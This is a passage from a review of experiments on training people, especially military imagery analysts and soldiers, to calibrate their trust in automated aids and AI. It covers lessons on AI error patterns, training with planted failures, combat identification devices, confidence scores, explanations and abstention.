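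Only 25 of the 50 people wrote the right rules. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad or too narrow, or that concerned the type of question instead of the topic. One wrote that the AI was good at questions about people, when it was good only at questions about musicians. The other 11 wrote nothing relevant. On a measure that gives partial credit, people with the right rules scored 62.8 out of 100 and the others scored 53.5. The rules may not have caused this difference, because careful people are likely both to write better rules and to give better answers.

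The taught group as a whole scored 58.2, about the same as the untaught group's 57.6. The comparison is not a fair test of teaching, because the untaught group could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

A correct rule did not guarantee a correct decision either. The AI's success depended only on the topic, so people with accurate rules should have scored close to 100 on the questions they gave to the AI if they followed those rules, except on two topics that the lessons left out. They scored 53.4, compared with about 47 expected from handing over questions at random. People may have been tempted to ignore their own rules because letting the AI answer saved them from reading the passage. Busy operators have a similar reason to accept an output they know they should check.

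### Traffic lights and exam questions

Because so many people had written poor rules, the 2023 study gave learners ready-made descriptions. It also used real AI models on two tasks. In one, people judged whether blurred photographs taken from a car contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions with the help of GPT-3.5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

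| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0 | 72.9 |
| People alone | 78.5 | 52.8 |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2 | 75.0 |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6 | 74.4 |
| People with AI, no lessons, but a recommendation on screen | 81.4 | 69.8 |
| People with AI, after lessons and with a recommendation | 79.9 | 73.7 |

On the photographs, lessons raised accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, and trained people working with the AI did better than people alone or the AI alone. The task is closer to an analyst's work on poor imagery than the others in this section, but the participants were members of the public and each judged only 20 photographs per condition.

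It is unclear what they learned. One of the program's descriptions covered scenes of "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits nearly any photograph taken from a car, so nobody could use it to decide when to trust the AI. Another group practised on cases that Domino had grouped and received feedback but no descriptions. That group scored 80.4%, 2.2 points below the group with full lessons. The standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so the experiment does not show that the descriptions added anything to practice and feedback.

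All participants, trained or not, also read a card listing the AI's accuracy in several categories. The AI was right on 90% of photographs with more than five traffic lights, 62% of those with one to four, and 86% of those with none. These figures don't help anyone decide whether to trust the AI on a particular photograph, because anyone who knows which category it belongs to already knows whether it contains a traffic light. A military warning that "the network misses camouflaged tanks" has the same problem, since an operator who has seen the tank does not need it. A warning about netting or treelines would be more useful, because an operator can notice those without having seen the tank.

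The lessons made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5 was much more accurate than the participants, and that its one-sentence explanations sometimes included a statement that it could not answer, which already warned people. The card may matter more, because the untrained group could read on it that GPT-3.5 was right 86% of the time on psychology and sociology but 42% on global facts, and so knew much of what the lessons taught.

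People also had little to gain from the training. In the three weakest subjects on the card, GPT-3.5 was right about 43% of the time. People who got 53% right in those subjects on their own would gain ten points there by ignoring its answers. If each of the 14 subjects supplied an equal share of the questions, this would raise overall accuracy by about two points, and the untrained group was already two points more accurate than GPT-3.5 alone. The comparison between trained and untrained people had a margin of error of nearly five points. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether lessons can work for language models in general.

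The on-screen recommendations were meant to spare people from having to recognise each kind of case, but they did not significantly help on either task. On exam questions, people who got recommendations without lessons took six seconds longer per question than people who got neither. They also scored five points lower, though that difference may be due to chance.

### Testing people's predictions

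Stringham and colleagues suspected that team accuracy was the wrong measure of such lessons. They repeated the exam study with the same descriptions and nearly the same questions, but instead of answering each question, participants said only whether they would use the AI for it, would not use it, or were uncertain. They judged 20 questions before the lessons and the same 20 again afterward.

Of 20 participants, 18 did better the second time. The average score rose by 0.88 standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect size above 0.8 large. But results varied widely between subjects, and the table shows the share of correct predictions for some of them.

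| Subject | Before lessons | After lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Sociology | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The taught descriptions mentioned every subject on which people improved except business ethics, and none of the three subjects at the bottom of the table. Participants had learned that the model did well on sociology, and seem to have counted moral scenarios as sociology. They expected the model to fail on 16 of the moral scenarios questions before the lessons, and on only three afterwards. They also seem to have applied a warning about mathematics to statistics and machine learning. An analyst who has learned that a network does well on towns could likewise assume that it does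 well on a refugee camp, and trust it more there after training than before.

The scores for single subjects are based on few questions, so they may be unreliable. On machine learning, people became more doubtful of the model and their score fell sharply. But their doubts were reasonable for the subject as a whole, because GPT-3.5 answered only 43% of machine-learning questions correctly in the study the questions came from.

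The overall improvement is uncertain too. No comparison group judged the questions twice without lessons, so some of the gain may come from thinking about the same questions again. Stringham and colleagues recruited the participants from their own network, mostly doctoral students in language processing and their friends. They had first tried online workers, but in a pilot with six people, they trusted the understanding of only two, even with rewritten instructions. People without a graduate background in computer science gained more from the lessons, 20 points compared with 11, which is encouraging for military training. Even so, some participants' accuracy after the lessons was as low as 25%.

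The scoring may also have enlarged the gain. Stringham and colleagues added questions that matched none of the descriptions, to see whether people would apply the lessons too widely. Participants got none of these right before the lessons, because the correct answer was that no description applied and they had not yet read the descriptions. Afterwards they got 63% right. These questions appear to have been five of each person's 20. If so, they raised the average score by about 16 points (0.25 × 63), most of the improvement. Recognising when a lesson does not apply is useful, but it is a different skill from knowing where the model fails.

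### Knowing that the system is wrong, without a better answer

Better predictions improve decisions only if people can do something useful with them. Suppose a warning covers a share *p* of all cases. The system is right on a fraction *s* of these, and whatever the operator does instead is right on a fraction *a*. An operator who recognises every such case, and would otherwise have followed the system, changes team accuracy by

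*p*(*a* − *s*)

In the snow example, *p* is 20% and *s* is 58%. The result then depends entirely on what the operator does in snow.

| What the operator does in snow | Accuracy in snow | Change in team accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the image alone, as well as in clear weather | 80% | +4.4 points |
| Judges the image alone, no better than the network | 58% | 0 |
| Judges the image alone, but snow hides the details | 50% | −1.6 points |
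| Waits for a second sensor that is right 95% of the time | 95% | +7.4 points |

These four operators know equally well when the network is likely to fail, so they would get the same score on a prediction test. But someone who measured only team accuracy would conclude that training had helped the first and last, done nothing for the second and harmed the third. Stringham and colleagues similarly point out that a person answering the exam questions may expect the AI to be wrong and still use its answer for lack of a better one. People working alone got only 53% of the questions right.

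In the experiments, people could rely only on their own judgment or the AI's answer. A military operator may also be able to ask a colleague, request another image or recommend against a strike, so the same warning can be more useful than it was in the laboratory. But these options take time, and a unit that receives a hundred doubtful images an hour cannot send them all to a second sensor.

Team accuracy can also rise when people have learned nothing about the AI. In the traffic-light lessons, people practiced with blurred photographs and were told the correct answers, so they may have become better at reading such photographs. Testing them again without the AI would have separated this improvement from what they learned about the AI.

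Trainers who use both measures can also see what to fix. If analysts still cannot predict the network's errors after a lesson on snow, the description or the examples need improving, and practice with real failures may help. If they can predict the errors but their decisions are no better, another lesson is unlikely to change much, and they need a second sensor or a rule that lets them leave the vehicle unlabelled.

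## Letting operators meet failures in training

Instructors can also have trainees practise with a system that fails, so that they find out for themselves what happens when they don't check it. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology have run the most detailed tests of this idea. Their participants were engineering students using a simulated aid with scripted errors, not a machine-learning system. The experiments are still useful because they measured separately whether participants checked the aid and whether they followed it when it was wrong.

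### A session with planted failures

*Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) put 24 students in charge of a spacecraft's simulated life support system. The system ran by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor broke. An automated aid then raised an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Students could check the aid at any time by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, but each click showed a reading for only ten seconds. They also had two small tasks that competed for their attention.

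The aid could miss a fault, which invited an error of omission, or name the wrong one, which invited an error of commission.

The students first spent four hours learning to find and repair faults without the aid. On another day they learned to use it, and the researchers told all of them that it could fail and that they should cross-check it. The aid handled all ten practice faults correctly for half the students and missed two of the ten for the other half. To make sure the second group noticed the misses, the researchers had them record every fault and gave them feedback after each 20-minute practice period.

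Everyone then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last. The results exclude one student who did not follow the instructions, leaving 23.

| Measure | Warned only | Warned and exposed to misses |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute when there was no alarm | 14.4 | 19.1 |
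| Overlooked the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Relevant readings checked before a repair | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had seen the aid miss faults in practice looked at the readings more often when it reported nothing, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault it missed afterward. The groups were small (18% of the students who had seen misses is two people), but the difference at the first miss is too large to put down to chance.

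The two groups did about equally well on the second miss, presumably because the warned group had by then experienced a miss too. The training therefore mattered most for the first failure in actual use, which for an analyst could be a missile launcher that the network did not flag.

A simple calculation suggests why a warning wears off. Suppose that people estimate an aid's failure rate as

(failures seen + 1) / (outputs seen + 2)

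which is a standard way to estimate a rate from a few cases. Just before the first miss in the test, both groups had seen the aid deal with 19 faults. A student who had seen no failures would put the rate at 1/21, or about 5%, and one who had seen two would put it at 3/21, or about 14%. Every correct alarm makes the warning seem less relevant. But the formula does not explain why the groups were almost equal at the second miss, when the estimates would still have been 8% and 17%. A first failure seems to change people's behaviour by more than its share of the evidence.

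The experiment compared experience of failures with a very vague warning. Students told that "the aid may fail" do not learn where to look, as they would from "the network misses tanks in snow," so the result does not show that practice works better than the specific descriptions covered in the previous section. Feedback also pointed out the failures, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the failures from the effect of the feedback.

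### Practice with one failure does not prepare people for another

Practice with misses did not change how students handled a wrong diagnosis. In both groups, students checked about 60% of the relevant readings before ordering a repair, and about three quarters followed the wrong diagnosis.

Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment of their own in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice instead of missing faults. Those trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than trainees who had only received a warning, but they did not check the readings more often when the aid reported no fault. The benefit was again limited to the kind of failure they had practised with. This time the benefit was more thorough checking, which does not guarantee that fewer people will follow wrong advice.

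The same pattern appeared after a longer delay in another experiment with a simulated control task. Forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with an aid that either was fully reliable, missed faults, or misdiagnosed them. They took a three-hour test a week later. Those who had trained with misses relied very heavily on the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than misses did.

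Bahner and colleagues see an advantage in operators being able to distrust one function of a system without distrusting the rest, because well-calibrated trust partly depends on this ability. Earlier research had found that distrust of one function spreads to others, which would make training simpler but would also lead people to reject good output.

Operators have to see each function of an AI product fail at least once during training. A product that finds vehicles, labels them and summarises reports can miss a vehicle, mislabel one or make a false statement about one. An analyst who has caught ten wrong labels in training may still not search the parts of an image where the product marked nothing.

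Practising with a system that stops working is also no substitute for practising with one that gives wrong answers. In another process-control experiment, people got used to an aid that was always right, and then it either disappeared or gave a wrong answer. The wrong answer reduced their accuracy much more than the disappearance did. Units may find outages easier to rehearse, because an instructor only has to switch the system off, but a wrong label doesn't give operators the obvious signal to take over that an outage does.

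### Following wrong advice less often

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) used a newer version of the simulation to test whether one wrong diagnosis protects people against the next. The researchers trained 88 students for about four hours to diagnose seven faults by hand, and admitted only those who passed a test the next day. On the third day the students worked with the aid. The researchers again told them that it was not perfect and to always cross-check it.

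The aid misdiagnosed the first fault of the session for half the students. All the students then saw it diagnose either five or twenty faults correctly before it got the last one wrong. The table shows how many followed that last diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses before the last one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (about half an hour) | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 (about two hours) | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
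| Both groups together | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A single earlier failure cut the share of people who followed wrong advice by 16 percentage points. Because there were so few errors in total, the true reduction could plausibly be from about 3 to 29 points.

The students who saw an early failure also checked more readings. In the two groups that worked for two hours, those who had seen the aid fail looked at 97.4% of the readings needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and did not take significantly longer. The increase is small, but it could matter because a skipped reading may be one that contradicts the aid.

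Even without an early failure, these students followed wrong advice much less often than those in the 2008 experiment, 20% compared with 74%. The comparison is rough because the experiments differ in several ways. One likely reason for the gap is that the later experiment admitted only people who had shown they could diagnose faults themselves, and they checked far more of the relevant readings. Planted failures give people a reason to check the advice, but they must also be able to recognise a wrong answer. Analysts who struggle to tell two tanks apart would probably gain more from practice with the tanks than from meeting the network's errors.

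Some students followed the aid even after checking all the necessary readings. Of the 11 who followed the last diagnosis, six had skipped at least one necessary reading. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of those four reported that the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. Reichenbach and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". The remaining student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and could not clearly explain why he had followed it.

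A supervisor who relied on click logs would conclude that all five had checked properly. An analyst can also zoom in on a vehicle out of habit and accept the network's label without noticing what the image shows. Instructors can test for this by stopping the exercise after a decision, as the researchers did, and asking what the trainee saw.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, and that it affects experts as well as novices. The Berlin results agree that training does not eliminate the bias, since two students still followed the wrong diagnosis after seeing the aid fail, but it would be too pessimistic to conclude that training cannot reduce it. The conclusion about experts matters because the military might otherwise expect experienced analysts not to need practice with failures. *Augmentation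 or erosion?* describes an experiment in which a supposed AI gave 27 radiologists ten correct suggestions and then got 12 of the next 40 wrong. Even very experienced readers rated only 45.5% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right. No group saw an early error, so the experiment does not show whether seeing one would have helped.

### How long the effect lasts

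These students' trust in the aid recovered before their checking declined. Their trust dropped sharply after the aid failed at the start of the session and was still low five correct diagnoses later. Reichenbach and colleagues estimate that it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for that one failure. The students kept checking nearly everything over the same two hours. A trainer who measured only trust might have thought the lesson had worn off when it was still affecting what the students did.

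The evidence from errors is less conclusive. After half an hour, six students who had not seen the early failure made errors, compared with none of those who had. After two hours, the counts were three and two. Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of correct diagnoses, but the error counts are too small to show whether the protection faded or lasted.

In the experiment with a week's delay, the differences in trust that training had produced between the groups disappeared during the test, once everyone had seen the aid fail. Some differences in behaviour remained, including a high error rate among people trained on misses.

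These experiments cover two hours and one week, whereas analysts may deploy months after a course and then see a long run of apparently correct outputs. A unit could track how often analysts catch errors over time by mixing a few images with known answers into routine work, including some that the network gets wrong. If analysts learned the answers afterwards, the tests would also serve as refresher training. Analysts would have to know in advance that such tests occur, and the software would have to keep the test images out of real targeting.

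### How many failures to plant

Too many failures could teach operators to reject good output. The Berlin experiments are a poor test of this because students who distrusted a diagnosis needed only a few more clicks to find the right answer in the readings. An analyst who distrusts a label has to fall back on a blurred image and may get it wrong. Neither experiment's results include how often students rejected correct diagnoses, which would show whether they had become too distrustful.

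The snow example shows the problem. An instructor has time for 100 images and could choose them in three ways.

| Session | Errors on snow images | Errors on clear images | Network's accuracy in the session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix as in use | 8 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 90% |
| Extra snow images | 21 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 78% |
| Extra snow images and extra errors | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 50% |

The first session is realistic, but eight errors in snow may be too few for trainees to notice a pattern. The second has more than twice as many snow errors and still matches the network's real accuracy in each condition. But a trainee who is right 80% of the time alone, and who remembers only that the network was right 78% of the time overall, would decide to ignore it in every condition. Team accuracy would then be 80% instead of 90%.

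The third session also misrepresents how often the network fails on snow images. If the only possible labels were "tank" and "truck", a trainee who saw the network fail on nine out of ten snow images might start reversing its answers on them. In actual use, that would lower team accuracy to 86.8%, even if the trainee always followed the network on clear images.

The second design is the best of the three, provided the instructor gives the results separately for snow and clear images and tells trainees how common snow will be when they use the network. The test should also include plenty of clear images and count how often trainees wrongly reject the network's answer.

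Some evidence suggests that a high failure rate in training does not cause lasting distrust. In another process-control experiment, 40 people trained for three hours with a system that was right either every time or half the time, then worked for two and a half hours with one that was right either every time or 60% of the time. Their training had no strong effect on how well they performed or how much they checked. This result also suggests that seeing many failures does not by itself make people better at using a system.

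### Planting failures in a learned system

The researchers could script an aid to miss the tenth fault, but an instructor cannot script a neural network to miss a tank. The instructor could change the network's output on some images by hand, but this can teach a false error boundary. If the instructor replaces "tank" with "truck" on randomly chosen images, most of the inserted errors will fall on clear images, where the real network is almost always right. Trainees would learn to check more, but they would look for errors on the wrong images.

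The better source is a collection of real images on which the current version of the network failed, along with similar images on which it succeeded. Finding these images requires the methods described earlier, and an update to the network can make the collection outdated.

The contrast between success and failure matters because a learned system's reliability often depends on the situation. Masalonis (2003), in *Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability*, created such a contrast in a simulation where a tool helped air traffic controllers detect conflicts between aircraft. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less so in "free flight" scenarios, in which some aircraft left their planned routes. Masalonis argues that people can misplace their trust when reliability varies predictably with the situation, and that training might help. A session that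 alternated the two kinds of traffic would make the pattern easier for controllers to notice than a random sample of the tool's errors would.

The Berlin experiments varied which function of the aid failed, not the situation in which it failed, so they cannot show whether an analyst who has seen the network miss tanks in snow will look more carefully for tanks under netting. Because both failures are misses, the analyst may search more wherever the network marks nothing. That would help with netting, but it would also take time on the many images where the network has missed nothing.

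Military units already have a suitable format for feedback, the after-action review, in which participants discuss what they expected, what happened, and why the two differed. For a learned system, trainees could write down before each block of images which outputs they expect to be wrong. Afterwards, the instructor would show the correct labels and ask the trainees to explain both the errors they missed and the correct outputs they rejected. The trainees could then state a rule, such as "it misses tanks when snow hides the tracks", and test it on new images. Testing matters because a rule that fits a handful of errors is often wrong, as Johnson and colleagues found with computer science students.

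Trainees could also try to make the system fail. In an experiment with autopilots, people who explored the autopilot with some guidance were later better than other groups at identifying which failure had occurred. An analyst could test a network this way by submitting images of the same vehicle in different weather and on different ground.

None of the failure-training experiments in this section used a learned system. The radiologists believed they were working with an AI, but the researchers had prepared its suggestions. The closest test with a real network is the traffic-light experiment by Mozannar and colleagues. People who practised with feedback but no written descriptions scored about three points higher than people who had no lessons, but they may only have got better at reading blurred photographs. A military version could test analysts before and after the session, with and without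 the network, and repeat the test some months later using failures the session had left out.

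## Matching trust to reliability

Practice with failures can make an operator check a network more, but the operator also needs to know which images the network is likely to get wrong. Much of the research on this problem draws on Lee and See's review *Trust in automation* (2004). They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance depends on trust, but also on workload, time and self-confidence.

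### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe two kinds of poorly calibrated trust. Overtrust can lead people to rely on a system too much (misuse), and distrust can lead them to reject it when it would help (disuse). They distinguish calibration from resolution, which is how much trust changes when the system's capability changes, and from specificity, which is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or times. An analyst whose trust has high functional specificity might trust a product to find vehicles but not to label them. With high temporal specificity, the analyst's trust would also drop when snow starts to fall.

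An operator can correctly estimate a network's average accuracy and still misjudge its accuracy in every condition. In the snow example, the network is right 98% of the time on clear images, 58% in snow and 90% overall. In the table, trust means the accuracy an operator expects from the network, and operators are assumed to follow the network whenever they expect it to be more accurate than they are, at 80%.

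| What the operator expects | Clear images | Snow images | Average | Resulting team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same accuracy everywhere | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Slightly lower accuracy in snow | 92% | 82% | 90% | 90% |
| Much lower accuracy in snow, but ten points too low throughout | 88% | 48% | 80% | 94.4% |
| The same difference, but twenty points too low throughout | 78% | 38% | 70% | 80% |

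The first two operators have the average exactly right, but the first overestimates the network's reliability in snow by 32 points, and the second expects a difference of ten points when the real difference is 40. The third underestimates the network everywhere but makes the best decisions, because each expectation still falls on the correct side of 80%. The fourth is ten points more pessimistic still and stops using the network altogether. The first two operators would rank highest on a questionnaire that measured only overall trust.

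Lee and See also sort the information behind trust into performance (what the system does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as intended). In the running example, these would be the network's record of errors, its dependence on churned soil, and the conditions it was designed for. People infer one kind of information from another. For example, an analyst who knows that the designers built the network only for desert warfare can expect trouble in snow before seeing any errors.

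Lee and See cite experiments in which some people's trust changed substantially with the automation's capability and other people's barely changed. In a 1993 experiment they describe, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while low scorers detected 18.7%. A unit therefore can't assume that its most suspicious analysts will catch the most failures. Another study they cite found that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did, so experiments on students may underestimate how much military personnel rely on such systems.

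### Looking for camouflaged soldiers

In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) tested trust on a task similar to an imagery analyst's. Students at Cameron University judged whether slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, each showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, which is a failure of resolution as well as calibration.

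Telling students why the aid might err prevented this distrust. Students who knew the reason trusted and relied on the aid more, even when its reliability did not justify this. The explanation may have made the errors seem reasonable. Parents in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment similarly forgave a chatbot's understandable mistakes more readily than its strange ones.

Such an explanation probably helps more if it shows operators which images to check. Suppose they learn that an aid errs because some shadows look like people. If only a few images contain such shadows, operators can check those and trust the rest. If nearly all do, the explanation accounts for the errors but doesn't narrow down which images to check, and operators may trust the aid more on all of them. An instructor could tell these effects apart by measuring reliance separately on images with and without the shadows.

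*Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems*, an earlier experiment with the same kind of slides, found instead that misuse was more common than disuse, with probabilities of 0.27 and 0.13, whatever the aid's reliability. In that experiment, 91 students judged 226 slides, either with no aid or with one that was right about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time.

These figures appear to be shares of the slides on which each mistake was possible, because the aids were wrong on only about 25% of slides on average. If the same shares held at every level of reliability, a student with the 90% aid would misuse it on 2.7 slides per hundred (0.27 × 10) and disuse it on 11.7 (0.13 × 90). A student with the 60% aid would misuse it on 10.8 and disuse it on 7.8. Students were more likely to make a mistake when the aid was wrong, but with a reliable aid, most of their mistakes would still come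 from rejecting correct answers. Some students would have made the same mistakes without any aid.

### What an "unknown" reading means

Combat identification means telling friendly, enemy and neutral people or vehicles apart before firing. With one device for this, a unit on the rifle sends out a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. As Bryant explains in *Combat Identification (15au)* (2009), a report from Canada's defence research agency, the lack of a reply can mean the target is an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is absent or broken. The device follows fixed rules, but an operator has to interpret a missing reply much as an analyst has to interpret a network's uncertain output.

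Bayes' rule shows how much the silence should change a soldier's judgement. Assume that enemies and civilians never send a reply, and let *f* be the share of friends who fail to. Then

P(hostile | no reply) = P(hostile) / [P(hostile) + P(neutral) + *f* × P(friend)]

The table applies this to two invented situations. In the village, 40% of the people a soldier meets are hostile, 20% neutral and 40% friendly. Near the base, 5% are hostile, 5% neutral and 90% friendly.

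| Situation | Friends who fail to reply | Chance that a person who does not reply is hostile | Chance that the person is a friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Village | 10% | 62.5% | 6% |
| Village | 40% | 53% | 21% |
| Near the base | 10% | 26% | 47% |
| Near the base | 40% | 11% | 78% |

Near the base, with transponders that work 90% of the time, an "unknown" reading makes it about five times as likely that the person is hostile, but the person is still more likely to be a friend. To interpret the reading, operators therefore need to know who is around as well as how reliable the transponders are. Even if every transponder worked, a third of the people in the village who did not reply would be civilians.

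Bryant summarises three experiments on such devices, two by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands and one by Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson. The researchers used signal detection theory to measure reliance separately from eyesight. The theory distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell enemies from friends, from response bias, which is how readily the person shoots. The researchers could calculate the best response bias from the share of enemies and how serious each kind of mistake was, then compare it with participants' actual bias.

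If shooting the wrong person and failing to shoot an enemy are equally bad, a soldier in the village should fire only if what they see is at least 1.5 times as likely to come from an enemy as from anyone else (60% / 40%). An "unknown" reading lowers that threshold to 0.6 if 10% of friends fail to reply and to 0.9 if 40% do. If shooting the wrong person is four times as bad, all three thresholds are four times as high, at 6, 2.4 and 3.6. A soldier who uses a threshold of 2.4 when 40% of friends fail to reply, instead of the correct 3.6, relies on the device too much.

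In the first experiment, people had difficulty estimating the device's reliability. Their beliefs about its reliability correlated with their trust, and their trust with their reliance, but beliefs and reliance were not highly correlated. Once the researchers told them the true reliability, their trust and reliance became appropriate. This result is encouraging because stating a number takes almost no training. A single number suits a device that fails at a steady rate, but telling operators that the network in the snow example is 90% accurate would leave them like the operator in the first row of the earlier table.

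The second experiment varied how people activated the device and how it displayed its answer. These changes affected trust but generally not reliance, so a trust questionnaire about a mock-up may not predict what soldiers do with the real equipment. The third experiment compared ways to show reliability. People distinguished friends from enemies better when a symbol degraded as reliability fell, and relied on the device more appropriately when the display showed reliability and the identification together rather than separately.

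### When knowing about a limitation does not help

In a similar simulation with a different device, telling people about a flaw did not prevent the errors it caused. *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011) tested 24 people with a handheld map that showed where friendly soldiers were. With up-to-date positions, such a map reduced shootings of friends compared with no aid. When the researchers delayed the positions by ten seconds, people shot significantly more friends, whether or not they knew about the delay. The number of enemies they correctly engaged did not change significantly.

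The delay may be harder to use than a reliability figure. Soldiers who know how often a device fails can demand more evidence before firing, but to allow for a map that is ten seconds old, they have to work out where each friendly soldier has gone since. Someone running at three metres a second covers 30 metres in that time, in a direction the map does not show. A warning that a neural network's training images are two years old may be similarly hard to use, because operators would have a reason to doubt its labels but no way to decide which ones to doubt.

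Telling people about a system's bias can also unexpectedly lead them to follow it. Justin Hollands, who worked on the Canadian project, told Motherboard in *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that people informed of an automatic target detector's bias were more likely to identify targets in line with that bias. If a detector reports too many targets, it would usually be more useful to doubt its reports. Hollands added that people still detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias.

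Only a few of these experiments involved serving soldiers. In *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, 12 soldiers fired rifles using an identification aid that was correct either 100% or 60% of the time. The aid's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets they shot at, but not how many threats they missed. The effect on friendly targets depended on how much the researchers had degraded the soldiers' vision. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information* (2024), on displays for the US Army's aided target recognition, found signs that people relied on the system more for distant targets. That would be sensible if distance impairs human eyes more than the system's sensors, but a neural network also has fewer pixels to work with when a vehicle is far away.

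### Confidence scores

A neural network can attach a confidence score to each label, which might save operators from having to learn where it fails. The network first computes a number *z* for each possible label, and usually converts these numbers to percentages with the softmax formula

*pₖ* = exp(*zₖ*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*)

If "tank" gets 3 and "truck" gets 1, the score for "tank" is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.7), or about 88%. The percentages for all the network's labels always add up to 100%. If "tank" and "truck" are the only labels, the network has to split 100% between them even for a photograph of a haystack, and one of the scores may well be high.

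Scores are calibrated if, for example, nine out of ten labels with a score of 90% are correct. Calibrated scores can still lack resolution, just as trust can. If the network in the snow example gave every label a score of 90%, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but would be the same in snow as in clear weather. If the unit then moved north, the network's accuracy would fall to 74% while its scores stayed at 90%, so they would no longer be calibrated.

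Good confidence scores can change what people trust without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used a task on which people and an AI were about equally accurate alone. The scores helped people match their trust to individual cases, but the final decisions were no more accurate. The researchers suggest that people also need knowledge the AI lacks, so that they can be right when it is wrong. In another experiment, people relied less on automated advice when its confidence score was low, but they also took longer and reported more work, and the scores had no net effect on the results.

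*Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) found that feedback meant to calibrate people's trust did not make them use automated advice more accurately. The feedback also did not add to the benefit of a more transparent system.

Readers may take a language model's fluent prose as a sign of accuracy. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence. People overestimated the accuracy of answers that came with the model's usual explanations, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people overestimated accuracy less and became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

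Such rewording improved both calibration and resolution, and an analyst who reads machine-written summaries could benefit from it without learning a list of failures. But the improvement depends on the model's internal confidence being informative. If a model misreads an intercept with high confidence, the reworded summary will still sound certain.

### Explanations that make wrong answers convincing

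An explanation could help an operator reject a wrong answer by exposing a bad reason for it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) tested this on three tasks with an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but explanations did not improve results further. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

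This resembles what happened with the camouflaged soldiers. Dzindolet's students heard why the aid might err in general, while the participants in 2021 saw reasons for particular answers. In both cases, people became more likely to accept answers overall, instead of better at telling right ones from wrong ones. A saliency map could have the same effect. If it highlights a vehicle that the network has labelled "tank", an analyst may take this as support for the label, even though the map would highlight much the same area if the vehicle were a truck.

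Hong and Roth found that explanations can still help people predict a model's other answers. But to show that explanations prevent over-reliance, a supplier would have to count separately how often they lead operators to accept wrong outputs and correct ones.

### Systems that decline to answer

A system can also abstain when its confidence falls below a threshold, giving no label and leaving the case to the operator, who then isn't tempted to follow a doubtful label. If the network in the snow example abstained on exactly the snow images, an operator who had never heard of the problem would reach the same 94.4% as one who understood it perfectly. The table shows what happens if the network abstains less accurately, assuming that operators follow every label it gives and that the snow images it does label are no easier than the other snow images.

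| Snow images on which the network abstains | Team accuracy with 20% snow | Team accuracy with 60% snow | Images left to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 94.4% | 87.2% | 20% or 60% |
| Half | 92.2% | 80.6% | 10% or 30% |
| None | 90.0% | 74.0% | None |

With perfect abstention, performance drops seven points after the move north and the operator's work triples. If a unit based its staffing on the first month's figures, its analysts might have to rush the difficult images or lower the threshold. A unit that relies on abstention therefore needs spare staff time when conditions get worse, which is also when it is likely to be busiest.

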